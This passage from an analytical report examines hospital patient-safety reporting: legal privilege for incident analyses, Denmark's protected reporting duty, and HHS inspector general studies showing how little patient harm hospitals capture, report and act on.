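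Hospital investigators can safely explain the causes of an incident in full, and other hospitals can use their findings. This is still better for learning than what happens after many data breaches, when lawyers may discourage any written analysis.

This arrangement can prevent patients from learning what happened to them. In Kitchen, the court protected even the facts in the root cause analysis, and Jackson Kelly notes that this applies even if the patient cannot learn them any other way. Florida's voters chose the opposite when they passed Amendment 7. Both positions are reasonable. A family that wants to know why someone died has a strong claim to the best account available, but the hospital might not have written that account if it had expected the family's lawyer to read it.

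### Whether reporting fell

Supporters of the federal privilege warned of serious damage. AQIPS (2015), an alliance of patient safety organisations, told the US Supreme Court that the Tibbs ruling could lead to a "breakdown of the national learning system" and lives might be at stake. The American Medical Association's *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case* said that disclosure in lawsuits could stifle information sharing.

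Both groups were arguing for a particular outcome, and neither based its prediction on a comparison of report counts before and after a ruling. No known study has made that comparison, so the deterrent effect remains a prediction.

A large fall in reporting seems unlikely in Kentucky, where incident reports had no privilege in malpractice cases before the Act. Tibbs mostly returned hospitals to that earlier position. Staff may also have been slow to react, since nurses write most incident reports and few are likely to follow case law on privilege. Hospital managers and lawyers do follow it, so any effect would probably appear first in the amount and detail of what hospitals send to patient safety organisations.

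This is hard to check because the scheme is confidential. Federal inspectors who asked hospitals which outside bodies they had told about harm left out reports to patient safety organisations, because the Act protects that information. The Act does allow the release of material that identifies nobody, so patient safety organisations could publish yearly totals for Kentucky, Florida and neighbouring states, which would show whether reports fell after the rulings.

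### Denmark's protected duty to report

Denmark avoided the American conflict by putting the duty to report and the protection for those who report in the same law. Since January 2004, its Patient Safety Act has required health professionals to report adverse events. Employers, health authorities and courts may not punish them for what they report. Danish aviation had adopted the same combination three years earlier.

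Reports in Denmark grew from several thousand in the first year to well over 100,000 a year a decade later. Much of that growth came from wider coverage. The law first applied to hospitals, but in 2010 Denmark extended it to services such as general practice and municipal care homes, and in 2011 it invited patients and relatives to report too. The rise is therefore weak evidence that hospital staff became more willing to report.

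The large number of reports makes one kind of reporting fatigue less likely, since people who had given up on the system would not have sent so many. But totals cannot show how carefully staff write the reports or whether anyone has time to read them. Many of the reports concern falls and medication errors that did little harm, and someone still has to find the unusual ones among them.

The Danish results might not carry over to the United States. Danish patients can seek compensation through a public scheme without having to prove that a doctor was negligent, so lawsuits are less of a threat to the person writing a report. An American state that adopted only the reporting law would not have this compensation scheme.

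### How much harm hospitals notice

The best evidence on detection comes from HHS's inspector general, who has twice checked hospitals' incident records against harm found by independent reviewers. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) used a random sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the patients' medical records for signs of harm, and doctors reviewed the cases they flagged. The inspector general's office then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system had recorded the event.

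Hospital staff had reported only 14% of the harmful events in the study to their incident reporting systems. Serious harm was no more likely to be reported than minor harm, and staff had reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. Every hospital in the study had a reporting system, so the problem was that staff did not enter most events into it.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals are known to have captured 35% of the harm events and missed 49%, and the office could not tell whether they captured the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The report's title could suggest that hospitals captured the other half, but they would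 have reached 51% only if they had captured every unclear case.

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780, discharged in October 2008 | 770, discharged in October 2018 |
| Harm events that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered questions about | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | A record in an incident reporting system | A record in an incident reporting system or another surveillance system |
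| Events captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Time between the harm and the survey | About 2 years | About 5 years |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The two studies behind the rise from 14% to 35% measured different things. In 2012 the office counted only incident reporting systems and treated reviews of medical records as a separate method, which many hospitals also used. In 2025 it counted other surveillance systems too. Of the 94 captured events, reviews of medical records flagged 54% and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Hospitals may therefore have become better at finding harm without staff becoming more likely to report it.

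The longer delay before the second survey could have moved the figure in the opposite direction, because hospitals may have lost track of events they had once recorded. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025) says only that hospitals "may have improved", and the evidence supports little more than that.

### Why staff do not report

Staff in American hospitals seem to leave events unreported mainly because they see nothing reportable, rather than for the more familiar reasons of fear of punishment and tiredness with forms. In the 2012 study, the office asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported each event. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought staff had not seen anything reportable, because there had been no obvious error, for example, or because the harm was a known side effect of the treatment.

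Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a definite moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection develops over days and may look like bad luck.

Another 25% of events were of a kind that staff usually reported but did not this time. The administrators suspected that staff lacked time or that each person assumed a colleague would report the event. Of all the evidence, this best fits reporting fatigue. The effect could be substantial, because reporting all of these events would have raised the capture rate from 14% to 38%. But the administrators were guessing about other people's reasons two years later.

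The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, similarly says that some staff don't report harm because they fear the consequences or find reporting burdensome or pointless, but that "far more often" they do not recognise it. It recommends software that searches electronic health records for signs of harm, so that detection depends less on busy staff noticing and recording it.

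Legal protection can do little to get harm reported if nobody has recognised it, so even a perfect federal privilege would probably have left most of the events in the 2012 sample unreported.

### What reaches the authorities

Hospitals also fail to report harm that they have recorded. Maxwell's team checked the 94 recorded events against Medicare and state reporting rules, and found that hospitals had reported five of the 15 they should have. They sent the CDC's system four of the nine infections that Medicare's rules covered, and told the states about one of the eight events that state laws covered. Two of the events not reported to the states had contributed to a patient's death.

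These are small numbers. The team also counted an event as unreported if the hospital did not know whether it had reported it, so the true reporting rate may be somewhat higher than one in three. But an earlier study by the same office found a wider gap. State laws covered 35 of 293 harm events, and hospitals had reported three.

Overlap cannot explain most of these failures to report, because only two of the 15 events had to go to both Medicare's system and a state. Confusion about definitions was a more important cause. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Several other hospitals wrongly thought that an infection fell outside the criteria.

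Overlapping definitions could still make such mistakes more common, since staff have to remember several sets of criteria, but the sample is too small to test that. It does show that even a single threshold can fail to serve its purpose if the people applying it have to make a fine medical judgement. California's AI law requires developers to make similar judgements.

Hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 events (9%) to outside bodies so that others could learn from them, compared with 33% of the events they were required to report. Mandatory reporting seems to have some effect, although the two groups of events differed in kind and seriousness.

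### Whether reports lead to action

Few of the reports that hospitals collected led to changes. In the 2012 study, hospitals were asked about 293 harm events. They had captured 40 of these, and five, or fewer than 2% of the 293, led to a change in policy. In the 2025 study, the office had enough information to assess 48 captured events, and 11 of them led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring.

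Not every event needs a new policy. Hospitals told the inspector general's office that they had skipped investigations because the harm was not preventable, because they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or because it was a recognised risk of the treatment. Some of these explanations must be right, since the office's reviewers judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm events in 2018. But a hospital that assumes an infection was unavoidable will not find out whether its cleaning routine caused it.

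The 2012 study also found that hospital staff responsible for patient safety could not see the information about a quarter of the reported events. The organisations that accredit hospitals may not have noticed. They told the office that they looked at how hospitals used information on harm, and examined how hospitals collected it only if a problem had emerged.

Those who receive reports therefore need time, access and authority to act on them, whatever the law says about who must file. More reports alone would not have helped the 2012 hospitals much. If they had captured all 293 events and still acted on one in eight, as they did with the 40 they did capture, they would have made about 37 changes. The rate would probably have fallen, because the same staff would have had seven times as many reports to read.

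The inspector general has concentrated on definitions. In 2012 the office recommended a common list of events for hospital staff to report, and the two federal agencies responsible for Medicare and healthcare research agreed. One of them had already produced standard reporting forms, which let patient safety organisations combine data from different hospitals. In 2025 the office was still asking the agencies to align their definitions of harm. They agreed again, but the office's website lists the recommendation as unimplemented, and the research agency's next update is due in February 2027.
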